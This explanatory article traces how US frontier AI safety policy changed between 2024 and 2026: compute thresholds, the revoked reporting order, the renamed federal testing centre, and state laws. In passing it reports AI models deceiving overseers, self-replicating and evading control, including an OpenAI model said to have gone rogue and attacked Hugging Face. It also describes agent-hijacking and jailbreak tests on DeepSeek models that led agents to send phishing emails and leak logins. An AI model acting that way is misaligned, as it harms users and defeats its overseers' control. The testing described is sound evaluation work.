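# Frontier AI safety measures that survived the turn to competitiveness framing

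## Which safety measures existed at the end of 2024, and what was withdrawn

Frontier AI safety measures are laws, government programmes and company policies meant to prevent severe harm from the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as help with building biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, and models escaping their operators' control. In the United States, most of these measures date from 2023 and 2024, when President Joe Biden's administration presented advanced AI as a source of large benefits and serious dangers that government had to manage. From January 2025, President Donald Trump's administration presented it mainly as a matter of economic and strategic advantage, above all over China. This competitiveness framing did not by itself repeal any measures, but some ended on the day Trump took office, and others continued under new names or justifications.

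In this debate, "safety" covers all severe harm from a model, including harm from its own misbehaviour, such as deceiving the people who oversee it. "Security" is narrower and covers misuse by adversaries, theft of the model and attacks on it.

### Frontier models and compute thresholds

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, so the term shifts to newer models as they appear. But lawmakers need to know in advance which models a rule will cover, so they usually set a compute threshold, the number of training operations above which the rule applies. The most common threshold is 10^26 operations.

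Developers can estimate the figure before training begins. A language model consists of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and it learns from tokens, which are words and fragments of words. For every token, each parameter takes part in about two operations (one multiplication, one addition) when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more when the training software works out how to correct the parameter. That gives a rule of thumb:

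operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For a model with 500 billion parameters and 35 trillion training tokens, the sum is

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.5 × 10^13) = 1.05 × 10^26

which lands just over the line. With 30 trillion tokens the same model would come to 9 × 10^25 and fall under it.

Counting operations requires a convention because computer chips often perform a multiplication and an addition as a single step. A draft Commerce Department rule in the Federal Register (2024) counts each such step as two operations. A developer who counted it as one would halve the total and could fall below the threshold.

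A deeper weakness is that a model's danger depends on what it can do, which training compute doesn't directly measure. A smaller model with better training data, or one built for a single hazardous field, can do more harm than a larger one. The Biden administration partly addressed this by setting a second threshold of 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

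### The measures in place in December 2024

Five measures made up most of the American position at the end of that year. Some were already working and some were still promises.

- Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, obliged developers of the most powerful models to report their training plans and safety test results to the Commerce Department.
- The AI Safety Institute, a new unit inside the Commerce Department, had begun testing models before their release under voluntary agreements with two developers, Anthropic and OpenAI.
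- Sixteen AI companies had pledged at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its severe risks below limits they had set themselves.
- Export controls, which the Commerce Department introduced in October 2022 and tightened in 2023 and again in December 2024, stopped companies from selling the most advanced AI chips to China without a licence.
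- A White House framework for synthesis screening, the checking of orders for made-to-order DNA or RNA and of the customers who place them, was due to bind federally funded researchers from 2025 by limiting which vendors they could buy from.

These measures differed widely in legal force. The chip controls bound exporters, and the screening framework would bind recipients of federal grants. The Seoul pledges were not legally binding. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that the institute's testing agreements did not make results public or include every frontier company. Only Executive Order 14110 legally required frontier developers to do anything about their models.

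### How the reporting duty worked

Biden's order applied to "dual-use foundation models". *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the official text in the Federal Register, defines these as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. Its examples are substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts who want chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software flaws automatically across many targets; and evading human control through deception. The last example brought a model's own misbehaviour, as well as its misuse, into a federal definition.

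Nobody can measure such abilities in a model that does not exist yet, so the duty was based on compute. Until the Commerce Department chose other criteria, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, biological models trained with more than 10^23, and computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. Such a cluster running at full capacity would complete a 10^26 training run in a little under twelve days.

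Developers had to report continuously on their current and planned training and how they protected it. They also had to report who held the model's weights and how those weights were guarded. Weights are the trained parameters, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Developers also had to submit the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model. Until the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued red-teaming guidance, the reports had to include any tests the company had run on biological weapons, software exploits, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and the model's ability to replicate itself.

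The section of the order that bound companies only required them to provide information. It did not let the government refuse or delay a release. The law firm Linklaters (2026) describes the order as having imposed "testing and reporting requirements", which slightly overstates what it required on testing.

To enforce it, the Commerce Department relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. The department sent companies a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 and followed it in September with a proposed standing rule. Each quarter, a company would have to disclose any training run above 10^26 operations that it was conducting or planned to begin within six months. The department would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company that had stopped such work would have to confirm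 this for seven quarters. The department would keep all answers confidential.

The department expected the rule to take companies a combined 5,000 hours a year. It estimated the number of companies over the thresholds at between zero and 15, and noted that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the 10^26 threshold. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a public tracker of AI policy documents, still lists the rule as a proposal in a copy dated November 2024. The reporting duty therefore existed at the end of 2024, but the permanent rule for carrying it out was not yet in place.

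The department's legal argument for the rule, the main federal safety duty of the Biden years, rested partly on competitiveness. Because the Defense Production Act concerns the country's industrial base, officials wrote in the Federal Register that defence manufacturers would have to build these models into their products "to remain internationally competitive". They said the government therefore needed to know how many companies were making the models, how reliable the models were and how well their makers protected them. Worries about weapons and self-replication came later in the same argument. Officials' justification for a measure is poor evidence of what it does, in the Trump years as well as the Biden years.

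### The change of framing, in its own documents

On 20 January 2025 Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the 59th of 78 entries in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). In the opening section he justified the whole list by citing diversity programmes, border policy and climate regulation, and did not mention AI. He also told his National Security Advisor to review every national security memorandum of the Biden years and recommend within 45 days which ones to rescind. The review covered an October 2024 memorandum on AI, which the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) had described as the formal charter of the AI Safety Institute.

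The replacement, Executive Order 14179, followed three days later. It made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security (Federal Register, 2025). Trump gave his advisers 180 days to produce an action plan. He also told them to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order and identify whatever conflicted with the new policy. Agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind those actions, and grant every exemption the law allowed in the meantime. They could keep any earlier action that did not conflict with the policy.

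On 11 February 2025 Vice President JD Vance took the message to an international AI summit in Paris, which followed earlier summits in Britain and Seoul. He told delegates that he had come to discuss AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (Vance 2025, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*). He argued that when a dominant company asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether the rule would benefit the public or the company. He was less dismissive of security, and promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse and to stop adversaries from acquiring dangerous capabilities. Near the end he allowed that not all concerns about safety "go out the window", but said that "focus matters".

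The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), released on 23 July 2025, opens by declaring a race for global dominance in AI, which it compares to the space race. *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford, 2025) identifies the rival as China. The plan's three pillars cover innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Much of the innovation pillar is deregulatory. It recommends that agencies find and repeal rules that hinder AI, and that agencies with AI-related funding consider how heavily a state regulates AI before funding projects there, though it says it does not seek to interfere with "prudent" state laws. The plan objects that Executive Order 14110 "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". This objection concerns what the order might have led to, which is consistent with the modest duty described above.

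The White House's AI Action Plan retains more of the older safety agenda than its introduction suggests. It has sections on interpretability (the study of how a model arrives at its outputs), control and robustness, methods for evaluating AI, and the federal response to AI incidents. Its security pillar covers chip export controls, biosecurity, and testing frontier models for national security risks. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, Bullock (2025) of the Institute for Law & AI put the testing section first among the plan's promising recommendations, because it accepted that the most powerful systems might soon pose new dangers. The plan consists of recommendations and has no legal force of its own, and Bullock warned that its value would depend on what agencies did with it.

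Some of the retained work also took on a new purpose. The plan calls for the testing centre, by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to examine Chinese models for agreement with Communist Party talking points. It calls for NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its voluntary guide to managing AI risk.

The Congressional Research Service describes "an apparent shift" from AI safety to AI security during this period. That seems right as a description of emphasis, but security was already a large part of the earlier policy. Most of what developers had to report under Executive Order 14110 concerned weapons, hacking and the theft of model weights, which are all security matters. The parts specific to safety concerned models' deception of their overseers and their ability to copy themselves.

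### What ended outright

The reporting duty ended on 20 January 2025, when the order that created it was revoked. After that, no standing federal rule required a developer to tell the government that it was training a model using more than 10^26 operations, how it protected the model's weights, or the results of its own tests for dangerous abilities. Owners of very large computing clusters no longer had to disclose the clusters' locations. The proposed rule on quarterly reporting no longer had an order to implement.

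The withdrawn measures also included Biden's instruction that the Commerce Department make American cloud companies report any foreign customer that used their machines to train a very large model. The department had a draft rule ready within three months, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024).

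Losing the reporting duty probably had little immediate effect. If the Commerce Department was right that hardly any model in use had crossed the threshold by September 2024, companies had little to report in January 2025. But the department expected the duty to cover more companies over the following years unless it raised the threshold, so the duty would have mattered most for models that nobody had built yet.

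California's Senate Bill 1047 failed almost four months before Trump returned to office, although it is often listed with the measures withdrawn after his return. State senator Scott Wiener's bill would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut the model down completely, undergo yearly outside audits and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that did not comply. These requirements would have been far stricter than anything in Executive Order 14110. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that a rule based on size and cost could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous,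 and that the bill applied regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. California enacted a narrower law a year later.

Many of the measures did not depend on the order staying in force. The Biden White House reported in October 2024 that agencies had finished more than one hundred tasks under the order, and revoking it did not undo published guidelines or completed risk assessments. The chip controls rested on export law, the testing agreements were between the institute and the companies, and the companies had made the Seoul pledges themselves.

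### Five tests of survival

Whether a measure survived is harder to determine than whether its office still exists, because an agency can keep its name but lose its staff, and a rule can keep its wording after officials stop enforcing it. Five questions, applied to each measure, distinguish these cases.

| Survival test | What to compare with the end of 2024 |
|---|---|
| Does it do the same work? | The task itself, such as testing models, screening orders or licensing exports |
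| Does it cover the same risks? | Whether a model's own misbehaviour is still in scope, or only misuse, theft and attack |
| Does it bind as strongly? | Whether it rests on a statute, an order, a funding condition or a promise, and what happens to those who ignore it |
| Does it have the same means? | Staff, money, access to models and legal power to demand information |
| Does it publish as much? | The methods, results and decisions that outsiders can read |

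Each measure is compared with its own earlier form, which was sometimes weak. Companies' answers under the reporting duty were confidential, so a successor that published nothing would do no worse on the last test. A successor that relied on voluntary participation would fail the third test, however thorough its work.

The tests only help if the list of measures is the right one. A list drawn from the safety programmes running in December 2026 would leave out any measure that had ended since 2024. It would omit the reporting duty, the only one of the five measures that put frontier developers themselves under a federal legal obligation. Starting from December 2024 avoids this mistake, but losses need the same scrutiny as survivals. The reporting duty was in force and then ended, whereas the government never adopted the quarterly rule it had promised, and SB 1047 was defeated before the change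 in Washington.

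## Four views of what happened: lost, renamed, moved or rightly narrowed

Observers have given four accounts of what happened after January 2025. Some say the United States lost momentum on AI safety. Others say the work continued under the name of national security. A third view is that states and companies took it over. Members of the Trump administration and their allies mostly hold that government had taken on too much and was right to do less. Few people hold one of these views in pure form.

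### Momentum was lost

On 29 September 2026 Trump announced that leading AI companies had signed a voluntary accord to police themselves. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes a response from Alexander Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, who worked on social media and AI policy in the Biden administration. Pascal said the only way to reduce the risks was through "robust legal liability, regulation and fundamentally changing the race dynamics" that lead developers to make unsafe decisions.

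He argues that competition pushes developers to take risks, and the public suffers when something goes wrong. Voluntary promises don't change this. A company that keeps its promise may lose time to a rival that breaks one, so promises are weakest when keeping them puts a company at a serious disadvantage. Liability would make developers pay for the harm they cause, and regulation would put the same burden on all competitors at once.

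Pascal wants more than a return to the Biden programme, since the enforceable accountability he is asking for barely existed in 2024 either. In an interview with Farrar (2026) in *Harvard Expert*, a month before the accord, he said policymakers should treat AI much as they treat other products and focus on the incentives of those who build and deploy it. He thought catastrophic risk from frontier models deserved serious attention but received a disproportionate share. He also worried about autonomous agents going rogue and about talk of a "race" with China.

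The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus defends the same position in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (2026). He observes that people on the "technolibertarian right" have begun to call for liability instead of regulation, and that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has amplified one of them. Marcus agrees that companies should pay for the damage they cause, but thinks liability is pointless without rules suited to AI. The investor Mark Cuban had told Sacks that somebody must first pass new laws or work out how the old ones apply. Lawsuits also come after the harm, so they are a poor remedy for a mass-casualty attack.

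Critics also describe the measures that remain as voluntary, poorly funded and secret. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, provides evidence for all three criticisms in its account of the federal testing centre. These weaknesses make one another worse. A body that cannot compel companies can still press them by publishing its findings, or attract them by offering tests they could not run themselves, but it can do little of either without publications or much money. Some people were more hopeful and thought the centre's move closer to the White House might bring it prominence and funding.

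One objection is that the 2024 testing agreements were also voluntary and did not provide for public results. The best reply is that the claim is about whether oversight kept growing. In 2024 the Commerce Department expected its planned reporting rule to cover more companies each year. Models have since become far more capable, so keeping oversight at its 2024 level would still mean falling behind.

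### The work went on as national security

The second view starts from the "apparent shift" from safety to security that the Congressional Research Service described in a July 2026 briefing on Executive Order 14409. Trump had signed the order the month before, setting up a voluntary federal review of models with advanced hacking abilities. The briefing's example of safety was encoding human values in a model, and its example of security was protecting AI from outside threats such as cyberattacks. Both examples are too narrow to cover checking whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, though Biden's order and Trump's action plan both asked for such work. The Service also noted that some tasks in the new order resemble tasks in Biden's order, which Trump had revoked.

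People who hold this view cite that resemblance and argue that a test of whether a model can break into a computer network gives the same result whatever the tester's office is called. The security label may even help, because it wins support from politicians who distrust the word "safety" and brings in agencies with classified knowledge of what attackers can do.

In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* called this "a sharp change" from a policy of rapid innovation without guardrails. It also reported that the AI Safety Institute had continued to test models after the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. If both statements are right, the White House's attitude changed more in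 2026 than the centre's work did.

Casey Newton wrote that month in Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* that the industry faced a regulatory environment that "looks awfully similar" to the one under Biden. He credited the change to Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at exploiting software flaws that officials saw it as a national security risk. His comparison holds for voluntary review before release, but not for the compulsory reporting of training runs and test results, which the agreements he described did not restore.

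Kevin Frazier, a senior fellow at the Civitas Institute, thought the same weeks ended a debate between accelerationists, who want fast release, and "doomers", who want extensive testing first. In *The End of the AI Binary* (2026), he called the collapse of that division overdue.

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, mixes the two vocabularies easily. In *Opening statement of Chairman Jay Obernolte*, from January 2026, he praised CAISI, whose new name omits the word "safety", for its work on the national security implications of DeepSeek, a Chinese model, and promised a bill to make the centre permanent. In July OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had gone rogue and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, Obernolte told a hearing that this loss of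 control "just underscores the urgency of CAISI's mission". He was presenting loss of control, the most contested part of the safety agenda under Biden, as part of CAISI's job.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, offers the most careful defence of the security approach. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation* (Rosen and O'Brien), its research director Brianna Rosen argues that the June order, though focused on cybersecurity, "begins establishing the institutional foundations" that more capable models will require. Agencies that learn to set a threshold, obtain a model early and share findings with its developer could later do the same for other dangers. But the order leaves out large parts of the old safety agenda. The institute's experts also wanted it to cover chemical, biological and nuclear risks and models that companies never release,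 and to include independent evaluators.

### The work moved to states and companies

State senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, and SB 53, the narrower law that followed in 2025. Route Fifty's *California senator dings 'ham handed' approach to AI preemption* (2026) reports a speech he gave in Washington that February. He argued that Congress should not stop states from acting when it had itself failed to pass laws on AI, privacy and children's use of social media. He was frank about the compromise in SB 53, saying "we tried one approach, the governor vetoed it, and now we try another approach". He thought the law would make a good national standard but should not be treated as final.

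Assemblymember Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes were the main sponsors of New York's RAISE Act, a similar law on frontier models. Bores had told WRVO (2025), a New York public radio station, that in many ways AI policy "should be at the federal level", but that states could experiment since Washington had done nothing. When California's law passed, both men went further, saying that the two states could create "a new, de facto national standard" in the absence of federal leadership (New York State Senate, *Sen. Gounardes and AM Bores*, 2025).

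That could work because there are only a few frontier developers, and they sell everywhere. A company that must publish a safety policy under California law has little reason to write a laxer one for Texas, so one large state can affect the models everyone uses.

Governor Kathy Hochul made the same argument when she signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. According to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025), she said New York and California had created "a unified benchmark" while the federal government lagged behind. On X she wrote, "The federal government doesn't care about protecting you from the harms of AI." But Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that she had first proposed replacing the whole bill with a weaker version, and that legislators won back only part of what she cut. Industry lobbyists had pressed for a text closer to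 California's, arguing that state laws should be uniform, so the unity she praised was partly a result of their lobbying.

Some policy researchers defend these laws by comparing them with the realistic alternatives. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) responds to several critics of the RAISE Act and SB 1047, including Frazier. It accepts some of their criticisms but argues that if such bills fail, the likely result is "worse law or no law at all", a bad outcome when the purpose is to prevent mass casualties. Rubenstein (2026), in *The Myth of Inevitability*, argues on moral grounds that unless Congress acts, states have a duty to protect their citizens.

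The claim about companies needs a different defence, because a company can withdraw its own policy. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, treats promises as one stage in a cycle. Governments set broad goals, companies find out how to meet them, the workable methods become best practice, and legislators can then write that practice into law. Even before then, best practice can support a negligence suit. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) explains that American courts ask whether a defendant followed reasonable practice, which may be stricter than common industry practice. A plaintiff could therefore point to a voluntary standard that the company ignored, even though no statute required it.

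This is a real source of pressure, but it depends on someone suffering harm, tracing it to a model and going to court. SB 53 does not make that easier. According to a release from the California State Senate, the law creates no new liability for harm caused by AI systems.

The legislators behind the state laws don't claim to have replaced federal action. In September 2026 Wiener, Bores and Daniel Didech, who wrote Illinois's law, asked developers to agree on a slower pace until safety research catches up, with outside parties verifying compliance. Their request suggests that they don't consider their own laws sufficient. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* (2026), from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, stresses that the pact would not replace state, federal or international action.

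### Government was right to narrow its role

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the official case when he renamed the AI Safety Institute. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of years of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". He said the new centre would instead focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

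The word "demonstrable" is important because a tester can give a model a hacking task and see whether it succeeds. It is much harder to test whether a future model will turn against its makers, and any answer depends heavily on the tester's assumptions. A small agency that spends its time on questions like that has less time for ones it can readily test, and may impose its own speculations on an industry.

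Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, argued in July 2025 that NIST, CAISI's parent, should work out what makes a good evaluation and that industry could then run as many as it liked, according to FedScoop's *Kratsios*. He complained that Biden had "hijacked" NIST and turned it into an agency for testing model safety, and mentioned in particular "x-risk evals", tests related to dangers to humanity's existence. He repeated the point to Congress in January, according to Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026), and asked for a focus on "advanced scientific metrology", the science of measurement.

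In July 2026 Kratsios told the House science committee that CAISI could use more resources for "the important work of testing and evaluation of these models". He may have meant only tests for security risks, which Lutnick's version of the centre had always included. Even so, this was a marked change of emphasis, because he had previously wanted industry to do the testing.

Sacks was more optimistic. In August 2025 he wrote that "Doomer narratives were wrong", according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). He argued that with five American companies competing at the frontier, the fear of a single model dominating all others looked far-fetched, though he allowed that this could change. He had also accused those warning of disaster of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

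Competition addresses the worry about one company gaining total power, but not the possibility that any of the five might release a dangerous model. Pascal holds that competition makes such a release more likely. This is probably the deepest disagreement between the first view and the fourth.

Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected even to voluntary guidance. IAPP's *US Senate hearing gives a preview of AI on Cruz control* quotes him calling guidance documents "something out of Orwell". He said Biden's order had encouraged states to consider audits and risk assessments that would burden start-ups. An analysis in Lawfare connects his outlook with the light-touch internet policy of the 1990s, which he praised in a 2024 article with former senator Phil Gramm, but argues that some rules strengthen a country's position. One example is a proposed requirement that advanced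 chips report their location so that officials can enforce export controls.

Cruz does not deny that AI carries risks. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership* describes the framework he published in September 2025 as combining light regulation with protection against "emerging risks". The committee's *We Must Do Both* takes its title from his later remark about acceleration and risk management.

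Supporters of a narrower role disagree about how narrow it should be. In June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6, after forcing Anthropic to suspend access to two models. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that Sacks, by then out of his post, recalled Trump's promise to win the race through innovation and warned that "We deviate from that strategy at our peril". Lutnick took the other side, writing that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress", and one of the models returned on a limited basis.

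On both the "lost" and "rightly narrowed" views, the government gave up part of its earlier agenda. The two views differ on whether that part was worth having. Counting tests and staff can help decide between "lost", "renamed" and "moved". Judging whether the narrowing was an improvement also requires asking whether the abandoned work would have prevented any harm.

### Does a renamed body do the same work?

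FedScoop reported in June 2025 that the primary role of the renamed centre "appears to be more or less the same". A month later Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, said the new name marked "a deeper change in national priorities", away from long-term risk and public accountability and towards speed and global competition. Both were writing before the centre had done much under its new name, with FedScoop comparing its duties to the old institute's and Carvao comparing its purpose.

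Lutnick's list of tasks can support either reading. It kept the voluntary agreements and the tests for weapons and hacking, but added the study of foreign AI systems and a duty to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments. Which reading is right therefore depends on how the staff spend their time.

If the staff still test American models before release, for the same dangers and with similar access, that supports the view that the work was renamed. If they now spend most of their time on Chinese models and technical standards, or if the same few people have many more models to test, that supports the view that it was lost. If the tests still cover weapons and hacking but no longer cover deception and self-replication, that would match what supporters of the "rightly narrowed" view wanted.

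### Do security measures also stop a model acting against its makers?

There is a good argument that cybersecurity measures also address loss of control. A model acting against its developer would need to break into systems, avoid detection and perhaps copy its own weights to another machine. A hacking test measures some of those abilities whether a person or the model chooses the target. Security measures that keep thieves from stealing the weights also make it harder for the model to send them out. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, was both a cyberattack and a loss of control.

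But most security tests measure what a model can do when asked, not whether it misbehaves unprompted or when there are signs that nobody is watching. Joe O'Brien of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy points out that companies use their most capable models internally first, often long before release, and never release some of them. A review that begins shortly before release would miss that period. He adds that using AI agents to defend government networks creates new alignment and control problems, so a security measure can itself increase the risk.

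Federal policy gives some attention to this side of the problem in the AI that the government itself uses. The Congressional Research Service cites a June 2026 presidential memorandum requiring that any AI national security agencies adopt be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable".

The second view, that safety measures were renamed, would be stronger if federal testers examined unprompted behaviour and had access to internal models, or if security controls had caught a model misbehaving. It would be weaker if the public and the government learned of misbehaving models only when companies chose to disclose them. Supporters of the fourth view, that safety measures were rightly narrowed, would need to show that ability tests caught the serious dangers while tests for deception mostly produced false alarms.

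### Can state law and company policy replace federal duties?

*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law provides no emergency response if officials learn of a catastrophic risk that is already under way. The group also thinks a federal version would have to let an agency adjust which models the law covers and which incidents companies must report. California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and can update its law when it needs to, whereas Congress may take years to amend one, so a text that is tolerable as state law could work badly as federal law.

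Evidence for the third view would include state officials receiving incident reports in time to act on them and penalising companies that break the law, and a developer keeping to its own policy even when that meant giving up a profitable release. The first view would gain support if companies softened their policies as the limits came closer, or if Congress or the courts overrode the state laws. An emergency that only federal officials had the information or authority to stop would count against the third view, even if every state law worked as intended. If companies behaved just as carefully in places with no such laws, supporters of the fourth view could fairly ask what the laws had added.

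### Does unpublished testing count?

In June 2026, after reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings, the Republican senator Ted Budd of North Carolina wrote to Kratsios and the national cyber director. His letter (Office of Senator Budd, 2026) welcomes the National Security Agency's part in testing and asks that CAISI's research still be published "to the extent possible". He argued for openness largely on competitive grounds, saying that open findings help other American researchers and that CAISI's reports on flaws in DeepSeek's models let businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products.

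Wiener wants publication for another reason, which is to let the public and outside experts evaluate the work that SB 53 makes companies show. This is his answer to critics who say the law lets developers "grade their own homework". The California State Senate contrasts the law with the European Union's AI Act, under which companies disclose their safety plans privately to an agency.

There are legitimate reasons for secrecy. A detailed report on a model's hacking skills could tell attackers which weaknesses to look for. Developers who know a benchmark can train their models to do well on it, and the AI entrepreneur Siméon Campos warned Axios that companies might "game" such measures to escape regulation. But secrecy also makes political misuse harder to detect. Newton reports that critics feared the administration would use reviews to hold back models it considered "woke". If a test is secret,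 outsiders cannot easily tell whether a model was held back for that reason or for a genuine security concern.

Whether confidential findings change anything should decide between these views. If developers repaired flaws or delayed releases because of them, the testing reduced risk, as the second and fourth views would predict. The first view is better supported if companies released their models unchanged or officials softened inconvenient results. But the people best placed to know work for the agencies and the companies, and both have reasons to give a flattering account.

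## Does the US government still test frontier models?

The federal government still tests frontier models before their release. It has agreements with five developers, up from two in 2024, but it publishes less about what it finds. The same small body within NIST has done this work throughout. It began as the AI Safety Institute, became CAISI in June 2025, and was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026.

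### From safety institute to standards centre

The US AI Safety Institute announced its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. It had agreed that April to test models jointly with its British counterpart. By the end of the year the two institutes had evaluated an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 and published a report on each, so the US government was at first more open than its agreements required. The British institute, AISI, still lists both reports.

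The agreements and the tests for hacking and weapons stayed in place when Lutnick renamed the centre, although Axios recalls that people had expected a move from AI safety to AI acceleration. The biggest change was in the centre's additional jobs. Besides evaluating Chinese models, it now had to measure how widely foreign systems were spreading and assess the state of international competition. Those last two jobs are closer to economic intelligence than to safety testing.

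### The evaluations of Chinese models

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the first result of the new remit, came out on 30 September 2025. It compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, or standardised sets of tasks. Some benchmarks were public, and CAISI built others privately with universities and federal agencies. The gap in ability was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

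The gap was wider in the security tests. To test for agent hijacking, the evaluators planted malicious instructions to see whether AI agents would follow them instead of doing what their users asked. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow the malicious instructions as those built on the American frontier models. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails and passed on users' login details in the simulation. When the evaluators used a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get round a model's refusals, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

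When Lutnick announced the 2025 report, he promoted it as proof that "American AI dominates", but its hijacking and jailbreak tests are ordinary safety tests that would work on a model from any country. The report found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. By May 2026, however, CAISI was reporting that a newer DeepSeek model was cheaper than its nearest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, which suggests that the staff were not tailoring their findings to suit him.

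In between, in December 2025, NIST published *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi solved 40% of the tasks on one hacking benchmark, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5, but slightly outscored GPT-5 on one mathematics contest. CAISI also asked Kimi politically sensitive questions in four languages. Kimi's answers in Chinese agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party's talking points, and its answers in English agreed with 7%.

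NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (May 2026) best shows why an independent tester is worth having. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro matched American models that were about two months old. CAISI tested it on nine benchmarks alongside GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Opus 4.6, and concluded that it was about eight months behind the frontier. The difference came largely from tests that DeepSeek had not reported. On GPQA-Diamond, a well-known set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which the model rewrites a software tool in another programming language, the scores were 44% and 78%. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look weak.

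To get a single figure out of nine benchmarks, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations, item response theory. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as an exam question with a difficulty δ, and assumes that

probability of solving the task = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. Software finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the successes and failures. On CAISI's scale, each additional 200 points of ability triples a model's odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds on any one task were more than twelve times higher. The eight-month figure comes from comparing such scores with the dates when American models reached them.

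### How a test before release works

CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. By then, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, it had renegotiated its older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to match Lutnick's instructions and the action plan, and had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. That number is hard to interpret because the agreements cover testing before and after release as well as other research, and NIST did not say how many evaluations fell into each category or which models they concerned.

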